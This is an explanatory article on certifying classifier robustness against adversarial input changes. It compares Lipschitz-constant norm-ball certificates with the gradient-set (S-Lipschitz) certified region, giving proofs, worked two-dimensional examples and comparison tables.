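# Certifying classifier robustness with the set of achievable input gradients instead of a norm ball

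## What does a robustness certificate promise, and how does a Lipschitz constant supply one?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A robustness certificate for a single input consists of a set of changes to that input and a proof that none of them alters the label. Researchers want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's label. Many trained neural networks have them. Random noise seldom produces one, but a computer search finds one with little computation.

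Testing a classifier against known attacks can't show that an unknown one will fail. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026) describes a long series of defences that seemed robust until someone wrote a stronger attack. A certificate covers every change in its set, including those that no attack has tried.

Robustness certificates are usually computed from the Lipschitz constant, a single number that limits how fast the classifier's outputs can change as the input changes. In *Certifying Ensembles*, Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023) replaced that number with the whole set of gradients the outputs can have, and called the resulting property S-Lipschitzness. Their certificate is easiest to understand as an improvement on the usual one, so this section explains the usual one first.

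### Scores, gaps and certified regions

A classifier with K classes computes a score f_i(x) for each class i on an input x, and predicts the class with the highest score, denoted A. The prediction gap r_i = f_A(x) − f_i(x) is A's lead over class i. For example, if a photograph's scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −0.5 for "ship", then A is "cat", the gap to "dog" is 1 and the gap to "ship" is 2.5.

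An input change δ is a vector with one coordinate for each coordinate of x (for an image, one for each colour value of each pixel), and the changed input is x + δ. The change may alter all the scores. The prediction stays the same as long as no rival scores higher than the winner, which means every score difference f_i − f_A stays at or below zero. At x this difference is −r_i, so δ must raise it by more than the gap r_i for rival i to score higher than the winner.

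Petrov and colleagues define a certificate at x as a set Q of input changes, called the certified region, such that the prediction at x + δ is the same as at x for every δ in Q. Two scores may be equal on the boundary of Q, so the guarantee there holds only up to ties.

Most of the literature reports a radius instead of a region. A radius of 0.3, for example, means that no change shorter than 0.3 flips the label. The radius describes a ball around the original input, but the definition doesn't require a ball. The harmless changes might extend far in one direction and hardly at all in the opposite one, and a certified region can have that shape too.

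A certified region can also be any subset of the harmless changes. Even the set containing only "no change at all" is valid for every classifier, though it is useless. Certification methods therefore differ in how much of the harmless set they can certify and how much computation the proof takes.

A certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same for every change in the region. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, so a classifier that confidently labels a cat as a ship can be certified to keep answering "ship". Certifying correctness would require access to the true label at the moment of prediction, and Brau and colleagues note that no current method comes close to having that. Researchers therefore score classifiers on test data whose labels they know. They fix a radius and report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels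 correctly and certifies at that radius. A classifier that resists attacks but offers no way to prove its robustness has a certified robust accuracy of zero.

### Norms, gradients and dual norms

To talk about small changes one needs a measure of size. A norm assigns a length ‖v‖ to each vector v. The length is zero only for the zero vector, doubling the vector doubles the length, and the length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the lengths. Reversing a vector leaves its length alone, so ‖−v‖ = ‖v‖, a property that matters a good deal later on. Three norms do most of the work in this field. For a change δ = (δ₁, δ₂) in the plane they are:

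- ℓ1: |δ₁| + |δ₂|
- ℓ2: √(δ₁² + δ₂²), the everyday straight-line length
- ℓ∞: the larger of |δ₁| and |δ₂|

The ball of radius ε in a norm is the set of all vectors whose norm is at most ε. In the plane, the ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its tips on the axes, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. For an image, the ℓ∞ ball allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once, whereas the ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to ε, whether an attacker changes one pixel or many.

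The gradient ∇f(x) of a score f is the vector of its rates of change with respect to each input coordinate. A very small input change δ changes the score by roughly the dot product ∇f(x)·δ. If the gradient is s = (1, 0.5), then δ = (0.1, 0.1) raises the score by 0.15, δ = (−0.1, −0.1) lowers it by the same amount, and δ = (0.1, −0.2) leaves it unchanged.

How much can a gradient s raise the score if δ has length at most 1? The answer depends on the norm that measures δ, and it defines the dual norm of s, written ‖s‖⋆. If δ has ℓ∞ length at most 1, the best choice moves each coordinate by a full unit in the direction that helps, and the score rises by |s₁| + |s₂|. So the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. If δ has ℓ1 length at most 1, the best choice spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the steepest rate, which makes ℓ∞ the dual of ℓ1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, since the best δ points straight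 along s. For s = (1, 0.5) the three answers are 1.5, 1 and about 1.12. In general

s·δ ≤ ‖s‖⋆ ‖δ‖,

which is Hölder's inequality, and the whole Lipschitz certificate rests on it.

### From the constant to a safe radius

A function f has Lipschitz constant L, in a chosen norm, if |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ L‖y − x‖ for every pair of inputs x and y. Any larger number also works, so the useful constant is the smallest. For a differentiable function on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the smallest constant is the largest dual norm that the gradient reaches. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states this for the ℓ2 norm, and the same reasoning applies to other norms. As t goes from 0 to 1, f(x + tδ) changes at a rate equal to the dot product of δ with the gradient at x + tδ. By Hölder's inequality, that rate is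 at most L‖δ‖, so the total change is also at most L‖δ‖.

Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero and so has no gradient there. The bound still holds if we replace the missing gradient with the set of limits that gradients approach near the kink, along with all weighted averages of those limits.

Now suppose that every score of a classifier has constant L. After a change δ the winner can have fallen by at most L‖δ‖ and a rival can have risen by at most L‖δ‖:

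f_A(x + δ) ≥ f_A(x) − L‖δ‖

f_i(x + δ) ≤ f_i(x) + L‖δ‖

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the winner with a lead of at least r_i − 2L‖δ‖. That lead is still zero or more whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ r_i/(2L). The runner-up has the smallest gap, so it sets the limit for all the rivals together. Writing r for its gap, the certified region is

Q = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ r/(2L)}.

The factor of 2 comes from assuming that the same δ lowers the predicted class's score and raises another class's score, both at the maximum rate the Lipschitz constant allows. This is pessimistic because a classifier may have no such δ. Giving each class, or each score difference, its own constant removes some of the pessimism.

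Luo et al. and Brau et al. both write the ℓ2 radius as r/(√2·L). This doesn't conflict with the earlier formula, because L means something different in each. In the √2 version, L bounds how far the whole vector of scores can move, measured in ℓ2. This is a stronger assumption than a bound on each score separately. If the vector can move by at most L‖δ‖, the winner's and the rival's scores can't both move by that much, so the radius is larger. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2 again.

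Petrov and colleagues give an example with two input coordinates. The winning score exceeds the runner-up by 1, and the largest ℓ1 norm of any score's gradient is 1.5. Because ℓ1 is the dual norm of ℓ∞, each score has Lipschitz constant 1.5 with respect to ℓ∞, and the safe radius is 1/(2 × 1.5) = 1/3. Both coordinates may change at once, each by up to 1/3 in either direction. At that limit, the winning score could fall by 0.5 and the runner-up could rise by 0.5, which would exactly close the gap.

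The same classifier, at the same input, gets a different certified region from each of the other two norms:

| Norm for input changes | Norm for gradients | L | Certified region | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 1.5 | square, radius 1/3 | 0.44 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1.12 | disc, radius 0.45 | 0.63 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 1 | diamond, radius 1/2 | 0.50 |

None of these regions contains another. The square's corner at (1/3, 1/3) lies outside both the disc and the diamond, and the diamond's tip at (1/2, 0) lies outside both the disc and the square. All three guarantees hold, so a change is safe if it lies in any of the three regions. Evidently the chosen norm determines each region's shape, and the classifier affects only its size.

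### Lipschitz certification in 2026

Once L is known, applying the formula takes little computation, because the gap comes from an ordinary run of the network (a forward pass). Finding L is the hard part. A neural network is a chain of layers, and multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid constant for the whole network. For a network trained in the ordinary way, however, this product is typically far too large, which makes the radius tiny. Researchers have therefore built networks whose constant is known in advance, usually by giving every layer a constant of 1 so that the product is also 1.

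Brau and colleagues sort the constructions by where they impose the constraint. Some add a penalty to the training objective that brings each weight matrix close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee orthogonality. (An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their ℓ2 length, so its constant is 1.) Others train free parameters and pass them through a formula whose output always has constant at most 1. The most recent approach uses a training algorithm that keeps the matrices orthogonal at every step. In every case, training must also widen the gaps, because a network with constant 1 and negligible gaps gives valid but negligibly small certificates.

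A Lipschitz-bounded network is attractive because it certifies an input deterministically in a single forward pass. Complete verification, which always determines whether a given radius is safe, is NP-complete for common ReLU networks. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over a classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, works with any network, but it needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image and leaves a small chance that a certificate is false.

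*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) addresses a long-standing objection to such networks, that they stayed small and did badly on large datasets. It trains networks of one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal throughout. The largest model labels 57.0% of test images correctly and has a certified robust accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. That radius is small, because if colour values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps uses all of it. A second model, trained for the much larger radius of 1, reaches 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified robust accuracy.

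Scale helped far more at radius 1, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison had certified 14.2% of images. At radius 36/255, a network with only 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7%, though it used extra computer-generated training images and LipNeXt did not. Even so, the two-billion-parameter model certifies a correct label for fewer than one in four images at radius 1.

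Two limits apply to all Lipschitz-based certificates. First, standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and as of October 2026 Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Second, a certificate is valid only if L is an upper bound, and a popular way to estimate a layer's constant approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, L will be too small and the certified radius too large. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws in the reference implementation of a well-known Lipschitz method. They showed a model with certificates for 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, even though adversarial examples existed inside the certified radius.

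Better engineering can supply a tighter L for larger networks, but L still measures only how large the gradients get, not their direction. For example, one score over a two-coordinate input might have the gradient (1, 0.5) everywhere, a second might have (−1, −0.5) everywhere, and a third might have gradients of every direction with ℓ1 norms up to 1.5. Increasing both coordinates always raises the first score and lowers the second, but may raise or lower the third. All three have the constant 1.5 with respect to ℓ∞, so the formula r/(2L) gives the same result for each at a given r. In the terms of Petrov and colleagues, using the constant replaces the gradients a classifier actually has with the smallest norm ball that contains them. That ball generally includes gradients the classifier never has, so harmless changes can go uncertified.

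## How does the set of achievable gradients bound the change in a classifier's scores?

The gradient-set certificate needs only one change to the proof of the Lipschitz certificate. The Lipschitz proof uses Hölder's inequality, which depends only on the gradient's length, to bound how fast a score can change along a path. The gradient-set proof instead uses the fastest rise that any gradient in the set could produce in the path's direction.

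For a single rival class i, let h be the score difference f_i − f_A and r the prediction gap. Then h equals −r at the original input, and class i scores higher than class A only where h is above zero. Let D be the set of all gradients of h over the inputs considered. With several rivals, the same argument applies to each, and a change is certified if it is safe against all of them.

### The steepest rise in a given direction

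Suppose that D contains three gradients, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −0.5), and consider the input change δ = (0.8, −0.4). Its dot products with the three gradients are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.2. So if h had the gradient (1, 0) all along the path it would rise by 0.8, and neither of the other gradients would raise it at all. The support function ρ_D picks out this worst case:

ρ_D(δ) = the largest value of s·δ over all s in D.

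(If D is infinite there may be no largest value, and ρ_D(δ) is then the smallest number that no s·δ exceeds.)

We can picture ρ_D(δ) by drawing the gradients as dots on paper, with an arrow from the origin in the direction of δ. We place a ruler at right angles to the arrow, beyond all the dots in the arrow's direction, and slide it back until it touches one. Then ρ_D(δ) is the distance from the origin to the ruler, multiplied by the length of δ. The distance counts as negative if the ruler passes the origin before touching a dot, in which case h falls along δ whichever of these gradients it has.

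The set D may extend a different distance in the opposite direction, so ρ_D(−δ) can differ from ρ_D(δ). In the example, ρ_D(−δ) is 0.4, half of ρ_D(δ), whereas a norm gives δ and −δ the same length.

The largest dot product with δ is always reached at the outer edge of D, so gradients in the interior don't affect the bound. The convex hull of D is the region a rubber band would enclose if it were stretched around the gradients and released, including the boundary. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of gradients in D. Its dot product with δ is the same weighted average of their dot products, which can't exceed the largest of them. D and its hull therefore have the same support function. Adding the gradient (0.2, 0.2) to the three above wouldn't change the support function, because it already lies inside their triangle.

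### Proof of the bound

As in the Lipschitz proof, follow h along the straight line from x to x + δ and add up its rates of change:

h(x + δ) − h(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇h(x + tδ)·δ dt.

Every gradient in the integral belongs to D, so every dot product is at most ρ_D(δ). The integral is an average of these dot products, so it is at most ρ_D(δ) too. Since h(x) = −r,

h(x + δ) ≤ −r + ρ_D(δ).

The right-hand side is zero or less whenever ρ_D(δ) ≤ r, which gives the certified region

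Q = {δ : ρ_D(δ) ≤ r}.

If the gap in the example is 1, the change (0.8, −0.4) leaves h at −0.2 or below, and rival i stays behind.

The proof uses only the gradients on the segment between x and x + δ, so D can be restricted to the gradients in a neighbourhood P of x that contains the whole segment. A convex P does so whenever it contains x + δ. Petrov and colleagues point out that the certificate then covers only the part of Q for which x + δ stays inside P. A smaller P usually contains fewer different gradients, which enlarges Q, but it also excludes more of Q from the certificate.

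### The shape of the certified region

Petrov and colleagues call the set of all δ with ρ_D(δ) ≤ r the polar set of D with radius r. (In convex geometry the term usually means the case r = 1.) In each direction from δ = 0, the set extends to the point where the gradient in D that increases h fastest in that direction would have raised h by exactly r. If ρ_D is zero or negative in a direction, the set extends without limit in that direction.

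When D is finite, the region is easy to write down. The largest of several numbers is at most r exactly when each of them is, so each gradient s contributes one condition, s·δ ≤ r. With a gap of 1, the three gradients give:

- (1, 0): δ₁ ≤ 1
- (0, 1): δ₂ ≤ 1
- (−0.5, −0.5): δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ −2

Each condition describes a half-plane, or a half-space when the input has more coordinates. Its edge is perpendicular to the gradient and lies at a distance r/‖s‖₂ from the origin, which represents no change to the input, so a larger gradient puts the edge closer to the origin. Here the three half-planes overlap in a triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, −3) and (−3, 1). A gap of 2 would double the triangle's size in every direction. Adding another gradient could remove part of the triangle but never enlarge it. If D is infinite, the overlap of its half-spaces may have a curved edge.

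The certified region can be unbounded. If h has gradient (1, 0.5) everywhere, the only condition is δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ ≤ r, so lowering both coordinates by any amount is safe. In *Gradients on sets*, Mankau and Schuricht (2018) proved that a function has a direction in which it must decrease throughout a region exactly when the closed convex hull of its gradients there excludes the zero vector. In the triangle example, the origin lies strictly inside the hull, so the certified region is bounded in every direction.

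### Kinks

The proof by integration requires a gradient at almost every point of the segment, but ReLU networks don't always have one. Petrov and colleagues prove their results for differentiable classifiers and add that they also hold when differentiability fails at finitely many points. That exception is too narrow for ReLU networks because, with two or more inputs, the kinks usually fill whole lines or surfaces, and a segment can run along one. For example, the function |x₂| has no gradient anywhere on the horizontal axis, so there is no gradient to integrate there.

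The bound still holds in such cases if we replace the missing gradient with the Clarke gradient, the convex hull of the limits that nearby gradients approach. This set is never empty, because a Lipschitz function has an ordinary gradient almost everywhere (Rademacher's theorem). ReLU has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so its Clarke gradient at zero is the interval [0, 1]. The Clarke gradient of |x₂| at any point on the horizontal axis is the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1).

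Lebourg's mean value theorem then replaces the integral. It states that for a Lipschitz function h there is a point z strictly between x and x + δ, and a vector s in the Clarke gradient at z, with

h(x + δ) − h(x) = s·δ.

If D contains the ordinary gradients on every side of each kink, then s lies in the closed hull of D, so s·δ is at most ρ_D(δ), as before. Kinks therefore don't weaken the certificate or require a larger set.

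Mankau and Schuricht use the same theorem, and one of their examples shows that a single gradient can predict the wrong change at a kink. At the point (1, 0), the Clarke gradient of x₁ + |x₂| is the set of all vectors (1, λ) with λ between −1 and 1. Using only (1, 1) to predict the effect of moving one unit along (0, −1) gives a fall of 1, but the function rises by 1. The support function of the whole set gives the correct change because it uses the λ that produces the largest increase in that direction, which here is −1.

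Software can also return a wrong gradient at a kink. The function ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Machine-learning libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule piece by piece. If the library takes ReLU's slope at zero to be 0, it will report a slope of 0 for this function at t = 0. Bolte and Pauwels (2020), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, proved that such errors occur only on a set of inputs with zero volume. They also proved that the convex hull of a broader set of possible outputs at each point contains the Clarke gradient. A set that contains everything the procedure could return over a region therefore gives a valid certificate, although it may include gradients that the function never has.

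### S-Lipschitz functions

The bound on h makes sense for any function, and Petrov and colleagues turn it into a definition. A function f is S-Lipschitz, for a bounded set S of vectors, if

−ρ_S(x − y) ≤ f(y) − f(x) ≤ ρ_S(y − x) for all inputs x and y.

Swapping x and y in the right-hand inequality gives the left-hand one, so the definition requires only one inequality to hold for every ordered pair of inputs.

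The ordinary Lipschitz condition is the special case where S is the ball of all vectors whose dual norm is at most L. Then ρ_S(δ), the largest inner product of δ with a vector in S, equals L‖δ‖, and the definition reduces to |f(y) − f(x)| ≤ L‖y − x‖.

Other sets express properties that a Lipschitz constant cannot. For example, if f is a function of one variable and S is the interval [0, 1], the definition requires f(y) − f(x) to lie between 0 and y − x whenever y > x. So f never decreases, and its slope never exceeds 1. ReLU satisfies this condition. A Lipschitz constant of 1 imposes the same limit on steepness but allows f to decrease.

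The proof by integration shows that a function with all its gradients in S is S-Lipschitz. Conversely, if a differentiable function f is S-Lipschitz, all its gradients lie in the closed convex hull of S. For any direction v and step t > 0, the S-Lipschitz condition gives f(x + tv) − f(x) ≤ tρ_S(v). Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives ∇f(x)·v ≤ ρ_S(v). If ∇f(x) lay outside the closed convex hull of S, a hyperplane would separate the two. Taking v perpendicular to that hyperplane and pointing toward the side containing ∇f(x) would then give ∇f(x)·v > ρ_S(v), which contradicts the bound.

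Petrov and colleagues state the converse for the hull itself, which is slightly too strong. If S is the open interval (−1, 1), the function f(x) = x satisfies the definition because the support function takes the limiting value 1, but f has slope 1, which is not in S. This does not affect certificates, because a set and its closure have the same support function.

### Nothing more follows from D and r alone

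No method can correctly certify a change outside this region from D and r alone. Take any change δ outside the region, so that ρ_D(δ) > r. Then D contains a gradient s with s·δ > r. Consider a classifier whose score difference is −r at x and has gradient s everywhere. Its gap is r, and its only gradient belongs to D. At x + δ its score difference is s·δ − r, which is above zero, so δ changes the prediction. Any method that certified δ from D and r alone would be wrong for this classifier.

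Petrov and colleagues prove the result for the case where all scores share one gradient set S. For a δ outside the region, they choose the gradients c and c′ in S whose difference c − c′ has the largest dot product with δ. They build a two-class classifier in which the rival's score has gradient c and the winner's has gradient c′. The gap at x is r, but the rival is ahead at x + δ.

This argument uses a different classifier for each δ. One might hope that a single classifier could fail in only a few directions, so that the region is wasteful for each one taken separately. That hope fails as well. The function that equals −r + ρ_D(δ) at x + δ has all its gradients in the closed hull of D, and it is above zero at every change outside the region. For the three gradients and a gap of 1, this function is

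h(x + δ) = −1 + max(δ₁, δ₂, −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2),

and the changes that leave it at or below zero are exactly those in the triangle.

Replacing "max" with "min" gives a function with the same three gradients and the same gap at x, but no input change of any size alters its prediction. The smallest of the input change's inner products with the three gradients is never positive, because a weighted average of them (a quarter, a quarter and a half) is always zero. The new h therefore never rises above −1. The certificate is the same triangle for both functions, because D specifies which gradients occur but not where. That triangle is exact for the "max" function, but it leaves out almost all of the safe input changes for the "min" function.

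### Overestimates at long range

The proof loses this information when it replaces every gradient along the path with the worst one in D. It loses more as the distance grows if the function is steep in one place and flat elsewhere.

*Beyond Lipschitz* (Dölz, Multerer and Palma, 2026) uses tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, to show that a Lipschitz constant can overestimate how much a function varies over long distances. On the interval from −100 to 100, the Lipschitz constant of tanh is 1, its steepest slope, which occurs at the centre. Between 0 and 100, this constant allows a rise of 100, but tanh rises by slightly less than 1.

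A certificate that uses a gradient set instead of a Lipschitz constant can remain too conservative in some directions. Suppose the score difference is h(z) = tanh(z) − 2 and we certify it at z = 0, where the gap is 2. Every change in z is harmless because h never rises above −1. The slopes of tanh lie between 0 and 1, so the support function is zero for any move to the left, and the certificate covers all such moves. For a move to the right, the support function equals the distance moved, so the certificate stops at a distance of 2 even though longer moves are also harmless.

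One remedy is to cut the path into stretches and bound the rise on each stretch with its own gradient set. Cutting the line from 0 to 100 at 1, 2, 3 and 10 gives five stretches, whose steepest slopes are 1, 0.42, 0.071, 0.0099 and practically zero, so h can rise by at most 1.56 in total. That is less than the gap of 2, so every change up to 100 is now certified. An image classifier would need much more computation, because paths leave the input in a vast number of directions and each would need gradient sets for all its stretches.

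Dölz and colleagues instead favour the modulus of continuity, the greatest difference in output between any two inputs at most a distance t apart. For tanh, it levels off just below 2 as t grows, while the Lipschitz bound keeps growing. But the modulus depends only on distance, so it omits the directional information in a gradient set. Their method also estimates the modulus from a sample of inputs, which can underestimate it, so the estimate is useful for diagnosing a network but not for certifying it.

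### Earlier forms of the idea

Bounding a function's change with a set of gradients is much older than research on adversarial examples. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, has long included a mean value form. This method finds a range for each partial derivative over a box of inputs, so the gradient set is in effect also a box. It then multiplies each range by the change in its coordinate and adds the results.

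Even a box can treat opposite directions differently. The smallest box around the three example gradients lets each coordinate of the gradient range from −0.5 to 1. With a gap of 1, it certifies input changes along the diagonal up to (0.5, 0.5) in one direction and (−1, −1) in the other. The triangle of gradients certifies changes up to (1, 1) in the first direction and has the same limit as the box in the second. The box certifies less in the first direction because it includes the gradient (1, 1), which is steeper along the diagonal than any gradient in the triangle.

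The nearest precursor of S-Lipschitzness comes from the theory of computation. Edalat (2008), in *A Continuous Derivative for Real-Valued Functions*, wanted a derivative suited to computable analysis, where every computable function must be continuous, but ordinary derivatives may jump or fail to exist. In earlier work on functions of several variables, the derivative had been a box with sides parallel to the axes, so it depended on the choice of coordinates. Edalat removed that dependence by replacing the Lipschitz constant with a compact convex set b of vectors. The condition is that, for all x and y in a given convex open region, f(x) − f(y) equals s·(x − y) for some s in b. On that region, this is the S-Lipschitz inequality with S = b.

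Edalat built the L-derivative from such sets. Its value at a point is the intersection of all the sets b that satisfy the condition on some neighbourhood of the point. He proved that it equals Clarke's gradient for functions of finitely many variables, although the two definitions look different.

Mankau and Schuricht use the same bound in optimization. They define the gradient of a function on a region as the closed convex hull of all its Clarke gradients there, and they bound the function's change with the support function of that hull. They use the bound to find directions in which the function is certain to fall, so that a minimization algorithm can take a reliable step. A robustness certificate applies the same inequality to find every input change that can't raise the function by more than r.

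In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) brought the L-derivative to neural networks, handling smooth and ReLU networks within one theory. They compute with boxes because general convex sets require more computation and obey a more complicated chain rule. Boxes lose some precision. For example, the Clarke gradient of the ordinary length ‖x‖₂ in the plane is a disc at the origin, and the smallest box around it is a square.

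Zhou and colleagues enclose a network's gradients in a box, then reduce the box to a single number, its largest ℓ1 norm, which serves as a Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ changes to the input. In one of their examples, the gradient's first coordinate runs from −1 to 1 and its second from −1 to 2, so the largest ℓ1 norm is 3. Keeping only this number loses the information that the function can climb twice as steeply when the input's second coordinate increases as when it decreases.

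The set-valued bound was already known when Petrov and colleagues used it in 2023, although their paper cites neither Clarke nor Edalat. Their contribution was to keep the gradient set through to the end of the calculation. By combining it with the prediction gap, they obtained a certified region with its own shape, where Zhou and colleagues had obtained a constant. They also proved that this region can't be enlarged without more information, and that it contains the region given by a Lipschitz constant in any norm. They wanted to compare the certificates of several classifiers with the certificate of their weighted average, so they needed a bound that stays as tight as possible when gradient sets are added together.

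## Why can no norm match an asymmetric set of gradients?

Reversing a vector doesn't change its length, so a norm ball that contains a gradient g also contains −g, even if the network never has the gradient −g. Suppose brightening a pixel can raise a rival's score difference quickly, while darkening the pixel can raise that difference only slowly. A Lipschitz certificate has to use the fast rate for both changes.

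A set of vectors is centrally symmetric if it contains −v whenever it contains v. Every norm ball centred at zero has this property, but a gradient set need not. A few lines of algebra give the exact loss from this mismatch. As before, h is the score difference for a single rival, with gradient set D, prediction gap r > 0 and certified region Q. The mirror image of Q, written −Q, consists of the changes whose reverses lie in Q.

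### The most that a norm can certify

Pick any norm, and let L be the largest dual norm of any gradient in D. Then h rises by at most L‖δ‖, and the norm certifies the ball

N = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ r/L}.

The factor of 2 in the earlier formula disappears because L now bounds the difference between the two scores instead of each score separately.

For every δ in N and every s in D, Hölder's inequality gives s·δ ≤ L‖δ‖ ≤ r. So ρ_D(δ) ≤ r, and δ lies in Q. N also contains −δ, so −δ lies in Q too. Hence N lies inside Q ∩ −Q, the set of changes δ for which both δ and −δ are in Q. Combining the certificates of many norms can't certify any change outside this set, because each certificate lies inside it.

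One norm reaches this limit. Define

‖δ‖_D = max(ρ_D(δ), ρ_D(−δ)).

The ball of radius r in this norm is exactly Q ∩ −Q, since both support values must be at most r. To see that it really is a norm, go through the rules:

- Reversing δ only swaps the two terms, and doubling δ doubles both.
- The value is never negative, because any gradient s contributes s·δ to one term and −s·δ to the other, and one of these is at least zero.
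- No gradient can raise h along a + b by more than the steepest rise along a plus the steepest rise along b. So ρ_D(a + b) ≤ ρ_D(a) + ρ_D(b), and taking the larger of two such functions preserves the inequality.
- If a nonzero δ had length zero, every multiple of it would lie in Q ∩ −Q. This can't happen when Q ∩ −Q is bounded.

Every gradient s in D satisfies s·δ ≤ ‖δ‖_D, so the Lipschitz constant of h in this norm is at most 1. The norm's certificate therefore contains all of Q ∩ −Q and, by the first argument, nothing else.

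If Q ∩ −Q is unbounded, it contains a line through zero, and every gradient in D has zero component along that line. This happens, for example, when a classifier ignores one pixel. A norm ball is bounded, so it can't cover the whole line. It can cover as much of the line as we like if the norm assigns small enough lengths along it, so norms can approach the limit but not reach it.

The limit also applies when the norm is chosen separately for each input. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) does this for randomized smoothing. It optimizes a noise level for each coordinate of each test image, which produces ellipsoids and stretched diamonds instead of balls. Stretching a ball keeps it symmetric, so these regions still contain −δ whenever they contain δ. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) also lets the noise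 have a nonzero mean, but the region in its theorem stays centred on the original input. The "asymmetric" in its title means that the noise differs between coordinates, not that the region differs between opposite directions.

### When the gradient set certifies strictly more

Q ∩ −Q is part of Q, and the two are equal exactly when Q = −Q. With one rival, this happens exactly when the closed convex hull of D is centrally symmetric. (Several rivals complicate the condition, although the gradient-set region still contains every norm's.)

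If the hull is symmetric, then ρ_D(δ) = ρ_D(−δ) for every δ. Q therefore contains δ exactly when it contains −δ, so Q = −Q.

Conversely, suppose that Q = −Q, and take any direction u. If ρ_D(u) > 0, then Q extends along u as far as (r/ρ_D(u))u. By symmetry it extends equally far along −u, so ρ_D(−u) = ρ_D(u). If instead ρ_D(u) ≤ 0, then Q is unbounded along u and, by symmetry, along −u, so ρ_D(−u) ≤ 0. But any gradient s gives ρ_D(u) ≥ s·u and ρ_D(−u) ≥ −s·u, so the two support values sum to at least zero, and both must be zero. The support function is therefore equal at u and −u for every u. Since a closed convex set is determined by its support function, the hull is symmetric about the origin.

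For the classifier, ρ_D(u) is the steepest rise of h along u over the inputs considered, and ρ_D(−u) is the steepest fall. A norm can match Q only if these are equal for every u, which is unlikely to hold exactly for a trained network. Even a slight difference makes Q strictly larger, though perhaps only slightly.

Whether a norm can match the gradient set S depends only on the hull of S, so Petrov and colleagues aren't quite right that every norm gives a smaller certificate whenever S differs from −S. For example, the gradients (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0.2, 0.2) form an asymmetric set, but the last lies inside the diamond spanned by the other four. The hull is therefore that diamond, which is symmetric, and the ℓ∞ norm certifies all of Q.

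An example from the paper shows why it matters to work with the score difference. A classifier with one input coordinate has the scores f₁(x) = x − 1 and f₂(x) = −x + 1. At x = −1 it predicts class 2 with a gap of 4. The difference f₁ − f₂ has slope 2 everywhere, so Q contains every δ ≤ 2, which covers every input that the classifier assigns to class 2. In one dimension every norm is a multiple of the absolute value, so every norm certifies only the interval of δ from −2 to 2. If we instead put the slopes of both scores into a single set, {1, −1}, and allow the score difference to have any slope that is a difference of two members, the possible slopes are −2, 0 and 2. The gradient-set certificate then shrinks to the same interval.

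This qualifies a comparison that Petrov and colleagues make for a classifier with two input coordinates. In their plot, the gradient-set certificate is larger than the certificates from six norms, including an ellipsoidal norm and one built from an arbitrary symmetric shape. But they use one gradient set for all the scores, which makes the certified region symmetric. The norms give smaller certificates because each norm bounds the scores separately. A norm fitted to the differences between members of the set would have matched the region exactly.

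### A triangle that norms can only half fill

Let D consist of the gradients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), and let the gap be 1. The three conditions, δ₁ ≤ 0.5, δ₂ ≤ 0.5 and δ₁ + δ₂ ≥ −1, enclose a triangle of area 2 with corners (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 0.5).

In the mirror image, both coordinates are at least −0.5 and their sum is at most 1. The two triangles overlap in the square where both coordinates lie between −0.5 and 0.5, because the conditions on the sum hold everywhere in that square. Its area is 1, which is the most that any norm can certify.

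| Certificate | L | Region | Area | Share of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | diamond, radius 1/2 | 0.5 | 25% |
| ℓ2 | 2 | disc, radius 1/2 | 0.785 | 39% |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | square, radius 1/2 | 1 | 50% |
| Gradient set | – | triangle | 2 | 100% |

The ℓ∞ norm happens to be the best possible norm here, so searching for a more exotic one would be a waste of time.

The change δ = (−1, 0.3) has dot products of −2, 0.6 and 0.7 with the three gradients, so h rises by at most 0.7 and the prediction stays the same. The opposite change, −δ = (1, −0.3), has a dot product of 2 with the first gradient, and if h has that gradient all along the path, the prediction changes to the rival. A norm gives δ and −δ the same size, so any norm that certified δ would also have to certify −δ.

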